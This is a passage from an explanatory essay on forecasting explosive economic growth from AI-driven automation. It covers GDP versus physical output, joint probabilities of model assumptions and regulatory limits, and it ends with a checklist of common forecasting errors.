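But this does not reconcile all the forecasts. GDP includes new machines and factories as well as consumer goods. If investment took half of all spending and the output of capital goods doubled every year, that output alone would add 0.35 per year to GDP growth. A forecaster who expects people to save half of their total income therefore can't also argue that explosive growth wouldn't show up in GDP.

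Whether to measure growth by physical output or GDP depends on what the forecast is for. Physical output is better for questions about military power, energy use or the number of robots. GDP is closer to what people pay for, and tax revenue depends on it, but it leaves out much of the benefit of goods that become almost free.

### From a possible rate to a likely one

A growth model shows what is possible, but a forecast also requires the probability of each condition. If Moll and Imas's five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the probability that all five hold would be 33 percent. At 60 percent each, it would be 8 percent. For a forecast that requires only three of them, the probabilities would be 51 and 22 percent. The assumptions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate factories would probably also automate research, so they are more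 likely to hold jointly than these figures imply.

Governments might also prevent the build-out. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but rarely stop it, because the profits would be enormous and the industry could move to whichever country allowed it. His view is plausible because a country with 1 percent of world output that doubled its economy every year would match the rest of the world combined in under seven years if all other economies stood still. However, it would need chips and machine tools from other countries in the early years, and they could refuse to sell.

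The result should be a set of probabilities, because an average would mislead. If the economy has a 13 percent chance of growing thirtyfold by some date and an 87 percent chance of growing 1.6-fold, the average is about fivefold, which is not close to either outcome.

### A checklist of errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Using the robots' growth rate for the whole economy | Output doubles as often as the number of robots while people still do most of the work |
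| Treating a robot's payback time as the economy's doubling time | The doubling time is the price of a robot divided by the wages it saves |
| Applying the long-run rate from the first day | The first doubling takes no longer than the third |
| Extending a trend from a tiny base | Output soon exceeds what suppliers of parts could support |
| Treating the maximum rate as the expected one | No step of the calculation allows for consumption |
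| Mixing present and future technology | Production methods stay fixed, but solar panels or batteries have 2030 prices |
| Ignoring the Earth's limits | The economy ends up more than about 500 times its present size |
| Confusing physical output with GDP | The forecast does not specify what doubles |
| Treating a possible rate as a likely one | The forecast gives no date or probability for full automation |
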